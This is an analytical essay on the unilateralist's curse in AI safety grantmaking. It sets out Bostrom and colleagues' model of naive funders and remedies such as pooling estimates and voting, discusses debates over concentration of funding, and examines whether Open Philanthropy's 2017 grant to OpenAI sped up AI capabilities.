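Bold and cautious funders both start from their own estimates of what a grant will do, but other funders could often make the same grant. If four foundations have read a proposal and turned it down, that is evidence that it is a bad idea. A fifth that funds it may have noticed something the others missed, or its estimate may have the largest error of the five.

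*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) works out how often the curse lets harmful projects go ahead, even if everyone wants to do good and nobody is biased towards optimism.

### How the most optimistic funder decides

Suppose any of N funders could pay for a project whose true value, V, none of them can observe. Each funder's estimate is V plus a random error that is independent of the other funders' errors. Each funder makes the grant if its own estimate is positive. Bostrom and colleagues call people who decide this way naive agents.

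Let F(x) be the probability that an error is less than x. If V is negative, a funder rejects the project unless its error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, so it rejects with probability F(−V). All N funders reject it with probability F(−V)^N, so at least one funds it with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

The table applies this formula to normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and +1.

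| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds a project worth −0.5 | Worth −1 | Worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

The funders in the table are equally competent, and any one of them acting alone would reject the project worth −1 about five times out of six. Adding funders makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also raises the highest estimate, which determines whether the project goes ahead. With five funders, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.2 on average.

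Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field, the company with the highest estimate of how much oil the field holds usually wins and often pays too much. A bidder that overpays loses its own money, but a funder that overestimates a project may harm everyone.

This arrangement rarely blocks good projects. If the project is worth +1, the chance that all five funders wrongly reject it is about one in 10,000.

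The curse does the most damage when a project's harm is about the same size as the funders' typical error. With five funders, the expected loss is 0.58 for a project worth −1 but only about 0.02 for one worth −3, because funders rarely mistake such a harmful project for a good one. But if their errors were twice as large, the chance that at least one of them funds the project worth −3 would rise from under 1% to 29%. Funders who can't estimate a danger well therefore have more reason to worry about the curse.

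Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The example fits the model only loosely, since Austin also wanted something to hunt.

### Which grants meet the conditions

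The curse applies only when several funders share a goal. AI safety funders broadly do, since they all want to prevent catastrophes from AI, though they disagree about how. If one of them stands to profit from a project, the problem is instead a conflict of interest, and better estimates of the project's effects may not change that funder's decision.

The curse also requires that each funder be able to get the project started alone. Several funders could pay for a $100,000 advocacy campaign, and an applicant rejected by four of them can ask a fifth. Few funders besides Coefficient Giving could have made the $36 million grant to Redwood Research. The curse is therefore mainly a danger with cheap projects, though some of these could still do enormous harm.

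Requiring a second funder's approval helps less than one might expect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, describes a similar problem in groups where any two members can start something together. If ten funders each have a 16% chance of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one approves is 82%, and the chance that at least two approve is still 49%.

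The model also assumes that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it. According to the essay, though, people who judge projects badly are also likely to carry them out badly. A funder that overlooks a project's dangers when deciding on the grant may overlook them again when supervising it, which would make the harm worse than the model implies.

The funders' mistakes have to differ as well, because correlated errors give a harmful project fewer separate chances of winning someone over.

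The case for deferring also depends on funders not being too pessimistic to begin with. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) noted that the curse can usefully offset excessive caution, though they thought such cases might be rare. Suppose every funder tends to underestimate projects by 1 unit. A single funder would then approve a project worth +0.5 only 31% of the time. With five funders acting independently, the chance that at least one approves it rises to 84%. Telling these funders to defer to one another would lead them to reject many good projects.

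The harm does not have to be permanent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people may waste resources undoing one another's work or notice the damage only after it has happened.

### Sharing information

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which says that people in this situation should act alone less often, to the extent needed to remove the group's bias. They suggested three ways to do this, the simplest being to share information before deciding.

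If five funders pooled their estimates and acted only when the average was positive, the chance of funding the project worth −1 would fall from 58% to just over 1%. The average is more accurate than any one estimate because some errors cancel. Funders can also share the reasons behind their estimates, and one of them may know something that changes the others' minds.

Outside criticism helps even if each organisation still decides alone. In a hypothetical example from the essay on digital minds, ten organisations each judge a difficult case correctly 90% of the time. The chance that none of them acts when it shouldn't is about 35%. If internal checks and criticism from other organisations cut each one's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. The figures are invented, but they show that even small error rates matter when many organisations decide separately. Even at 3%,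 at least one of the ten would make a harmful mistake in about a quarter of such cases.

But funders may not know who else is considering a project, and consultation takes time. Sharing the information is also sometimes dangerous, since a funder who asks ten colleagues to assess a method for making a virus more contagious tells ten more people about the method. Funders may still disagree after everyone has seen the same evidence.

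### Raising the threshold for acting alone

A funder that can't consult the others can still allow for what they might think. Its decision to make a grant changes the outcome only if everyone else declines, so it should estimate the project's value assuming they all have, even before it knows whether that's true.

Suppose the true values of proposals average zero and vary about as much as the funders' errors. A funder who estimates a proposal at +1, and knows nothing else, should expect a true value of +0.5, because high estimates are partly luck. If the funder then learns that three other equally competent funders each put the proposal below zero, the expected value falls to about −0.4. The funder would have made the grant on its own estimate but should now refuse.

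Funders can apply this reasoning by setting a higher bar. On the same assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each of two funders should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above about 1. With four funders, the higher bar reduces the chance that someone funds the project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also reduces the chance that someone funds a good project worth +0.5 from 99% to 77%.

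To use these thresholds, a funder has to know how many others are considering the project, how accurate their judgments are and whether they have raised their own thresholds. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually do such calculations, and noted that the value of a project is seldom a single number. A funder can still use a rougher rule, such as asking for stronger evidence when it believes several competent funders have had the chance to support a risky project and none has.

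### Deferring in action

Funders can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". A funder outvoted on a grant can still believe it was a good idea.

The simplest version is to let one member of the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of the tallest person. With five funders and a project worth −1, letting one funder decide cuts the chance of a harmful grant from 58% to 16%, because only that funder can make the mistake. A majority vote cuts it to 3%, since at least three of the five would have to be wrong. A majority vote would also approve a project worth +1 about 97% of the time.

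A group can use an existing institution instead of setting up a vote, as when scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. Groups sometimes create a new procedure, as American biologists did in 1974 when they paused some genetic research until they could discuss its safety.

If a real vote is impossible, a funder can imagine one and make the grant only if it expects a majority of the others to agree. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so an enthusiastic funder may wrongly expect a majority. The exercise still helps if the funder knows it is usually more optimistic than the rest.

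A vote among AI safety funders would leave out philanthropists who decided that the field's projects were harmful and gave their money elsewhere, as well as the people who would suffer if a project went wrong. Bostrom and colleagues saw arguments for including both groups, and for excluding voters who intend to ignore an unfavourable result.

Deference can also strengthen people who are already powerful. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagined a criminal cartel in which each boss stays because the others want it to continue. An applicant with nowhere else to go may reasonably see an agreement among large foundations as a threat, even though the foundations are not cartels. Bostrom and colleagues also conceded that people who acted alone may have done more good than harm in the past.

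One funder's restraint achieves little if the others don't hold back too. If one of five naive funders stops making risky grants, the chance that someone funds the project worth −1 falls only from 58% to 50%. But its restraint also does little harm when a project is good, because one of the other four will almost certainly fund it, unless they can't afford it or never hear about it.

### When any one funder can refuse for everyone

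The same problem occurs in reverse when each member of a group can block a project. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto, so one of them can stop a resolution that the other four support. If five funders must all approve a project worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

Funders can create this problem unintentionally if they turn down every proposal that any other competent funder has rejected, because this gives each of the others a veto. In the earlier example, a funder with an estimate of +1 should expect a true value of +0.5 before it hears from anyone else. One refusal from an equally competent funder lowers that to about +0.06, so the grant is still barely worth making. It would take more refusals to make the expected value clearly negative.

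A funder who defers to others should therefore weigh their refusals, but also needs to know the reasons for them. A foundation may decline because it has run out of money or does not work on the subject. Neither reason is evidence that the project would do harm. If a funder counts every rejection as a warning, it will refuse many good projects because other funders had different priorities.

### Why rational funders would not follow their own estimates

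The model's high rates of harm depend on funders being naive. A funder who understands the situation and reasons carefully will hold back without a rule telling them to conform.

This reply relies on the mathematics of juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. Under this rule, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others have voted guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may take those votes as strong evidence of guilt, and vote guilty too. The paper shows that the unanimity rule can lead to frequent wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

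A funder who can act alone is like a juror who can acquit alone. Suppose a project is equally likely to do good or harm, and the good would be as large as the harm. Each of five funders receives a signal that is correct 75% of the time. One of them gets a favourable signal and plans to make the grant.

The funder's grant matters only if the other four decline. If they follow their own signals, all four must have received unfavourable ones. The funder's favourable signal cancels one of these, leaving three. Each multiplies the odds against the project by three, so the odds are 27 to 1 that the project is bad. The funder should refuse, even though its own evidence supports the grant.

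But if all five funders reason this way, none of them will ever make a grant, and nobody can infer a funder's signal from its refusal. A funder with a favourable signal should then ignore the other refusals and go ahead, which brings back the original problem. The solution is for each funder to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. The other funders' refusals are then just enough evidence against the project to offset one favourable signal, and no funder can do better by changing its own behaviour.

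With 15 funders and signals that are 75% accurate, each funder should act on a favourable signal about 15% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues already described this remedy for signals this accurate in the 2013 version of their paper, and noted that people should act on a favourable signal less often as the group grows.

The funders would still make many mistakes. The table compares four ways in which the 15 funders could decide.

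| Method | Chance of funding a bad project | Chance of missing a good project | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 99% | Almost 0% | 49% |
| Each acts on a favourable signal 15% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One funder decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All vote and the majority decides | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning cuts the chance of funding a bad project by more than half. But the 15 careful funders still make more mistakes than a single funder deciding for all of them, because they can't combine what they know. However large the group becomes, the chance of funding a bad project stays above 40%, and the chance of missing a good one rises only to about 19%.

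The result also depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the possible benefit. If a bad project would do twice as much harm as a good one would do good, each funder should act on a favourable signal only about 6% of the time. The chance of funding a bad project then falls to 19%, but the group misses just over half of the good ones.

The reply is therefore right that the curse is not inevitable, but it gives little reason to let funders decide separately. If the other 14 funders are naive, a bad project will go ahead in 98% of cases even if the one careful funder always refuses. In the table, a majority vote does far better than independent reasoning, provided that funders vote honestly and their errors are independent.

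### Whether people reason this way

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the jury theory on groups of three and six people, using majority and unanimous voting, with and without discussion beforehand. When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed towards innocence. These participants seem to have allowed for what the others' votes would reveal, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

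The groups' verdicts followed the theory less closely. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted. So people may adjust in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and small departures from the theory can change the group's decision.

Jurors may find the reasoning easier when they vote one after another. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* suggests that jurors who see several others vote against what their own information indicates are more likely to realise that the remaining vote could be decisive. Funders often consider a proposal at different times, so they could learn from earlier refusals in a similar way, but only if they hear about them.

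Companies seem to handle the problem well in auctions, but this is weak evidence that funders correct for the curse. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms bidding in US federal auctions behaved much as rational bidders would. A company that overpays can learn to bid lower next time, whereas a philanthropist may never find out that a grant did harm.

The most direct evidence comes from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants on decisions in which any one person could impose a risky event on everyone. Participants shared the same goal but had different information. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imaginary scenarios, while in others, members of the public played economic games.

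People often imposed the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But they wanted to avoid being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes refused to impose an event that looked desirable. Overall, they imposed the event too often, as Bostrom and colleagues would expect. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

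Large AI safety grants often meet both of those conditions, so the funders who make them may be less prone to the curse than most participants were. But a funder will fear responsibility less if it expects nobody to trace the harm to its grant. Fear of blame is also a poor substitute for considering what other people know. The experiments suggest that people neglect the curse, but they tested choices in imaginary scenarios and games, which differ from a foundation's decision about a grant.

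### Where other safeguards already exist

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but questioned how often people need to apply it, because many institutions already prevent one person's mistake from doing much harm. In Armstrong's example, a researcher finds a promising malaria drug but sees signs that it might have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to detect those side effects and can stop the drug before it reaches patients.

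He made a similar argument about business. Most people may be right that a new company will fail, yet society benefits when many entrepreneurs try. A funder who backs an unpopular theory in AI safety research can defend the grant in the same way, as long as a wrong theory would waste only time and money.

Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Institutions learn from past problems, so they may not be ready for an unprecedented disaster. People also have little data on such disasters and must rely on theoretical models, so their estimates differ widely. Armstrong described future AI as a new, under-regulated technology with a risk of rare but extreme harm, and thought it called for extra caution.

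Even within AI safety, some grants have more safeguards than others. Graduates of a funded training programme still need to find jobs, and employers and colleagues can reject their bad ideas. But if a foundation pays someone to publish a dangerous method online, others may have no chance to stop it. A funder therefore has much more reason to find out why others declined to fund the publication than why they declined to fund the training programme.

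## The case for many independent funders

Deferring to other funders makes sense only if other funders exist. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and a project it turns down may not get funded elsewhere. Some people therefore worry more about one dominant funder's mistakes than about several funders acting alone.

Jack Lewars, who runs a firm that advises major donors, made this case in a July 2026 essay. He preferred two separate organisations of Coefficient Giving's present size to a single Coefficient Giving twice as large. He disclosed a conflict of interest, because he earns his living from donors who want independent advice and manages a small global health fund, and he told readers to discount his recommendations accordingly.

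### What can go wrong with one large funder

Lewars judges concentration by asking whether another donor could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest one left. He thinks many of Coefficient Giving's grantees have no such alternative. One programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can then determine whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. An organisation that works this way may drop a good idea before the funder hears of it.

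The field also inherits the funder's blind spots. A foundation can ask its own staff to argue against each other, but Lewars expects people in separate organisations to disagree more usefully than the same people in one office. Coefficient Giving partly agrees, writing in 2025 that other funders could correct its blind spots and that it had sometimes wished they had made different bets from its own. Its main donor, Good Ventures, also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding. For example, certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures, and a second large funder could support them.

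If one donor provides most of a field's money, a scandal or a fall in that donor's wealth would hurt most grantees at once. Lewars points to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its collapse did great damage, although the foundation had supplied only a fairly small share of effective altruism's funding.

Lewars also doubts that one organisation can make every size of grant well. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 seed grant need different timetables, amounts of checking and levels of risk tolerance. He would like small funders to get projects started, mid-sized ones to help them grow, and the largest to fund the best at scale.

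Finally, a dominant funder influences which projects people propose. Smaller organisations tend to follow its view of which causes deserve attention, and founders learn what it likes to fund. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count proposals that were never written.

In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation, and many people praised him for not building his own foundation. Lewars treats this as a cautionary tale and thinks a second foundation of similar size would have done more good. Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his legacy and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts, though Lewars does not claim that worries about concentration were the main reason. The example proves little, since nobody knows what a separate Buffett foundation would have funded.

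Most of these arguments are about good work that never happens. The argument about blind spots also applies to harm, because a dominant funder that overlooks a danger may repeat the mistake across much of the field.

### How separate the existing funders are

Lewars says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. The latest figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* broadly support him. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, nearly seven times as much as Longview Philanthropy and more than ten times as much as any other funder listed. Its forecast for 2026 is about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview. Two European organisations, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, may give up to about $100 million each.

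Some of these organisations share donors, so counting them overstates how much independent money there is. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its 2026 main round for two donors, Tallinn, who is funding $34.1 million of the recommended grants, and Dustin Moskovitz, who is funding $29 million. Moskovitz's fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. If Moskovitz lost his fortune, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons would all have less to give.

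Funders that share a donor are less likely to share blind spots if different people judge their applications. Twelve part-time recommenders worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators. But one of those fifteen also heads the Transformative AI Fund, so the same person may evaluate an applicant who approaches both. Astralis is more clearly separate financially, because it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

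### The projects that a small group misses

Four years before Lewars, MathiasKB objected in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022), a post on a forum for effective altruists, that about a dozen people were giving out hundreds of millions of dollars. However able they were, these grantmakers could not know everything, so they relied on rough signs of quality, such as whether someone they knew could vouch for the applicant, whether the applicant had an impressive background, and whether the plan fitted their own ideas about what works. Each sign is reasonable, but if every grantmaker uses the same ones, they will all miss the same talented people.

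MathiasKB compared grantmakers to antivirus programs. Two programs that detect the same 90% of viruses are no better than one. If two programs each detect 90% but their errors are unrelated, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and together they detect 99%.

The comparison leaves out false alarms. If each program also wrongly deletes 5% of harmless files, and those errors are unrelated too, running both will delete almost 10% of harmless files. In grantmaking, a false alarm is a grant to a project that nobody should have funded. Adding an independent funder therefore gets more good projects funded but also more bad ones, which is often worthwhile when the bad ones can only waste money.

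MathiasKB wanted to keep the existing funders and supplement central grantmaking with other methods. One was regranting, in which several people each get a budget to spend as they judge best. The post's main example, seven months before FTX went bankrupt, was a programme run by FTX's charitable fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now does something similar on a larger scale. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants, and the combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

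Commenters on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* raised the unilateralist's curse. One replied that it should be weighed against the good projects that central funders miss, and that nobody could tell by guessing which problem was larger. To limit the danger, others suggested having a central team screen out harmful proposals and letting many funders choose among the rest, or trying new methods only in areas such as global health, where a bad grant does less damage.

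Another reader proposed recruiting grantmakers from different countries and academic backgrounds without increasing their number. This seems especially suitable for risky grants, because it reduces shared blind spots without adding anyone who can act alone. But it would leave grantees just as dependent on one funder.

Some readers doubted that central control prevented much harm. One argued that because AI is a fashionable cause, an applicant whom the main funders reject may still get money from a rich individual who knows little about the field. This reader wanted grantmakers who feared a project would do harm to tell the applicant so plainly, and to offer a conversation with a specialist who could explain the danger. At present, a rejected applicant may not know whether the funder thought the project dangerous or merely weak.

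### A handful of funders who compare notes

Lewars calls the unilateralist's curse perhaps the most worrying objection to his proposal, and says it is easy to imagine someone in AI safety supporting a harmful project by accident. He argues that the curse is a reason to have a handful of large, professional funders instead of hundreds of small ones. Even with the money that Anthropic's founders may give away, he expects fewer than fifteen organisations comparable to Coefficient Giving. They could compare notes, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

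Having only a few funders gives little protection by itself, since the curse is already severe with four or five in the model of Bostrom and colleagues. Lewars's answer therefore depends on funders sharing what they know and changing their decisions in response. But if each funder rejects any project the others dislike, applicants will again face what is in effect a single judge. One of MathiasKB's readers suggested that funders agree to refuse projects they all consider harmful and otherwise follow their own views. That would stop obviously dangerous projects, but not one that a single enthusiastic funder thinks is safe.

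Lewars also claims, wrongly, that none of the remedies in the original paper puts a single decision-maker in charge. One of them is to let the tallest person decide. Bostrom and colleagues found this remedy unattractive because it doesn't protect the group from that person's errors and few people would accept it. Their paper therefore supports Lewars's worry about an unchecked funder, but not the idea that having one funder makes the curse worse.

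One advantage of having several large funders is that each can say another's grant looks dangerous without risking its own survival. A lone funder can still listen to its staff and to outside critics, but many of the people who know its work best depend on its money or hope to receive it.

Lewars hopes the new funders will take the opposite side of what he calls 60:40 calls. For example, Coefficient Giving might decline to fund a research idea because it thinks the idea will probably fail, while another foundation funds it because it thinks the idea will probably work. If the second foundation is wrong, it loses its money. But if the two disagree about whether a campaign will do lasting damage, a grant from the second foundation exposes everyone to that risk, even though Coefficient Giving refused to fund the campaign.

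Lewars admits other drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations may hire them away from the old ones. The new foundations will probably make worse grants at first, and two funders may each pay in full for the same project. He regards these as short-term problems in moving to a better long-term arrangement. That is less reassuring in AI safety, where many funders expect the most important decisions to come within a few years, when the new foundations would still be learning.

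### The historical defence of acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history may count against their own principle of conformity, since it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed it. Much of what people now recognise as progress began with dissenters whose contemporaries were hostile to their efforts.

Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

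Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, used this concession to make a general defence of acting alone. He argued that people already face strong pressure to conform. They want to fit in and stay loyal to their friends, and those who dissent may lose money or promotion, or in some countries go to prison. He thought a further rule favouring conformity would slow progress in most areas, and he wanted anyone who opposes an action to describe the specific harm it would do.

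His list of people who did good by acting alone includes Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom. Both acted against people who did not share their goals, so the curse does not apply to them. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made the same objection about Ellsberg, whose colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed.

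Another of Hornbein's examples, Ignaz Semmelweis, fits better. In the 1840s he had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and deaths fell sharply. Other doctors also wanted their patients to live, yet many rejected his explanation. But if Semmelweis had been wrong, the clinic could have stopped the hand-washing and lost little. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, did face a possible catastrophe. He is famous for holding back despite the warning, so his case supports caution as much as boldness.

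In reply to the historical objection, Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people remember successful dissenters better than unsuccessful ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This weakens the historical evidence but doesn't reverse it, because a few enormous successes can outweigh many failures, as hits-based funders often point out. Some of the harm done by conformity is also missing from the historical record, because nobody remembers a dissenter who gave in and never published.

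Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that other pressures once kept people from acting unilaterally as often as they should have. If past scholars deferred too much to authority, the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Whether people should now conform more would then depend on whether the old pressures remain. Bostrom and colleagues think these pressures have weakened in science, where prizes now reward originality, but Hornbein thinks they are as strong as ever.

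Both may be right about different people in AI safety. Large foundations face little pressure to agree with anyone, and hits-based giving encourages them to look for projects that others neglect, so they may benefit from more restraint. Their grantees face a lot of pressure to agree because they need the next grant, so they could use more independence.

Bostrom and colleagues added that Ellsberg's imaginary vote might have gone the other way if it had included outsiders, such as the American public. Similarly, the people whom a grant could harm might be more or less willing than the foundations to take the risk.

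### What history can show about catastrophes

Anyone able to study the historical record would find that no gamble had destroyed humanity, whether past gambles were safe or just lucky. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues noted that many separate bets on science may have been one large bet, because they all depended on whether scientific progress would turn out well. If so, the long run of successes is much weaker evidence than it appears.

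Even a well-documented case can remain unsettled. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed at first to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Whether he should have kept silent depends on whether there is ever a nuclear war, and Bostrom and colleagues thought it might still be too soon to say.

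Readers of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagreed about whether modern technology makes the past a poor guide. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas an invention today could determine whether humanity survives. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own time. When someone cited the printing press as an earlier technology with vast effects, yet another reader answered that a book changes little unless many people choose to read it and accept its claims.

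Dissenters have a good record largely because other people could test their ideas and reject the bad ones. Where nobody could do this, the record is worse. Armstrong gives the example of leaded petrol, which did enormous damage because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to detect and control pollution. Its makers wanted profit, so the case does not fit the curse exactly, but it shows what can happen when nobody can catch a mistake.

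History therefore offers good evidence for backing an unpopular research idea that others can later test, but very little for paying to publish a dangerous method. Hornbein acknowledged that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but he thought that people there already understood the dangers and that well-meaning individuals played at most a minor part. Neither is true of AI safety, where funders dispute which grants are dangerous and philanthropists pay for much of the work.

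## Whether AI safety grants have sped up AI capabilities

The harm AI safety funders argue about most is speeding up AI capabilities. The dispute is mainly about a grant to OpenAI, early investments in Anthropic, research on training AI with human feedback, and grants for testing AI agents.

### What a claim of acceleration has to show

Someone who says that a grant sped up AI has to show that the grant caused some piece of work and that nobody else would soon have done it. They also have to estimate how much time the world lost and weigh that against whatever the grant achieved for safety.

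Suppose a grant pays for a training method that makes the whole field 2% faster, and another team would have published the same method a year later. The grant has brought later AI systems forward by 2% of a year, or about a week. If the other team was only a month behind, the grant has brought them forward by about 14 hours. If the researchers also had an even chance of getting the money elsewhere, the expected speedup from the grant is half as large. The harm is therefore smaller when other teams or donors would have stepped in, but it isn't zero.

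It is often hard to tell whether a safety grant increased an organisation's capabilities work, because the organisation can move its money around. The grant may free up other funds for building larger models. Or it may pay for safety research that the organisation would otherwise have skipped, in which case it adds little to capabilities.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work.

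Open Philanthropy published its case for the grant in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage analysis of policy problems and research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He also planned to encourage high-quality basic research, which could make AI more capable.

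The foundation reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than groups working only on reducing risk. It did not discuss whether $30 million would help OpenAI build powerful AI sooner. Three years later, its staff still listed the effect of faster AI progress as an open question, so sign uncertainty may partly explain the omission.

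OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this broader arrangement. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most worth getting close to. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all this at the time.

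A 2026 court case gave some idea of how much $30 million mattered to OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused its leaders of betraying the non-profit mission. By OpenAI's count, he had donated $38 million before leaving the board in 2018, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told jurors Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during talks about the organisation's future. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have replaced half of the $20 million a year Musk had been giving. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about OpenAI's mission, and neither side had to prove that early donors sped up AI.

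These figures make the grant look important. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, disagreed in comments on a forum for effective altruists. After going back through messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money earlier, and would have raised funds and created its for-profit company before 2019. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped AI up.

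Some of this fits the court evidence. OpenAI's founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Moskovitz's other suggestion, that OpenAI could have drawn on the "up to $1B" its original donors had promised, looks weaker because Musk, one of those donors, stopped at $38 million. Moskovitz and Karnofsky were also judging their own decision.

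A commenter who disagreed with Moskovitz compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract very large investors. At those odds, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success. The same grant raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that can already afford 100 draws, and barely changes it for one that can afford 1,000.

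Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI company, he had seen investors put in money after much smaller milestones. To keep going, OpenAI would have needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million, rather than a spectacular result.

The grant may have had a larger effect through OpenAI's reputation. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously approval from a leading funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Such approval could make OpenAI a respectable employer for talented people who worried about AI.

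In a later forum discussion, a defender of the grant guessed that people with such worries had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The defender did not think most of them were there because of the grant. But if the grant accounted for even 2% of that effect, it brought powerful AI forward by about four days to three weeks. Although the 2% is invented and the rest is a guess, the example shows why a calculation that counts only the money could miss most of the acceleration.

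The same defender thought the speed-up was worth accepting. Making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would, in the defender's view, easily justify making the race 0.001% faster, though the defender believed the true speed-up was much larger than that. A critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might do more harm than the extra 5% would do good, but admitted that a decent argument could change that view. Neither had a way to work out how much added safety would make up for the lost time.

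There is little evidence of what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Another forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

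Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that during the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI director Helen Toner and other former insiders to attack the credibility of chief executive Sam Altman. The testimony is relevant to the value of a board seat, because directors can restrain a company only if they can trust what its managers tell them, but it does not settle what Karnofsky accomplished.

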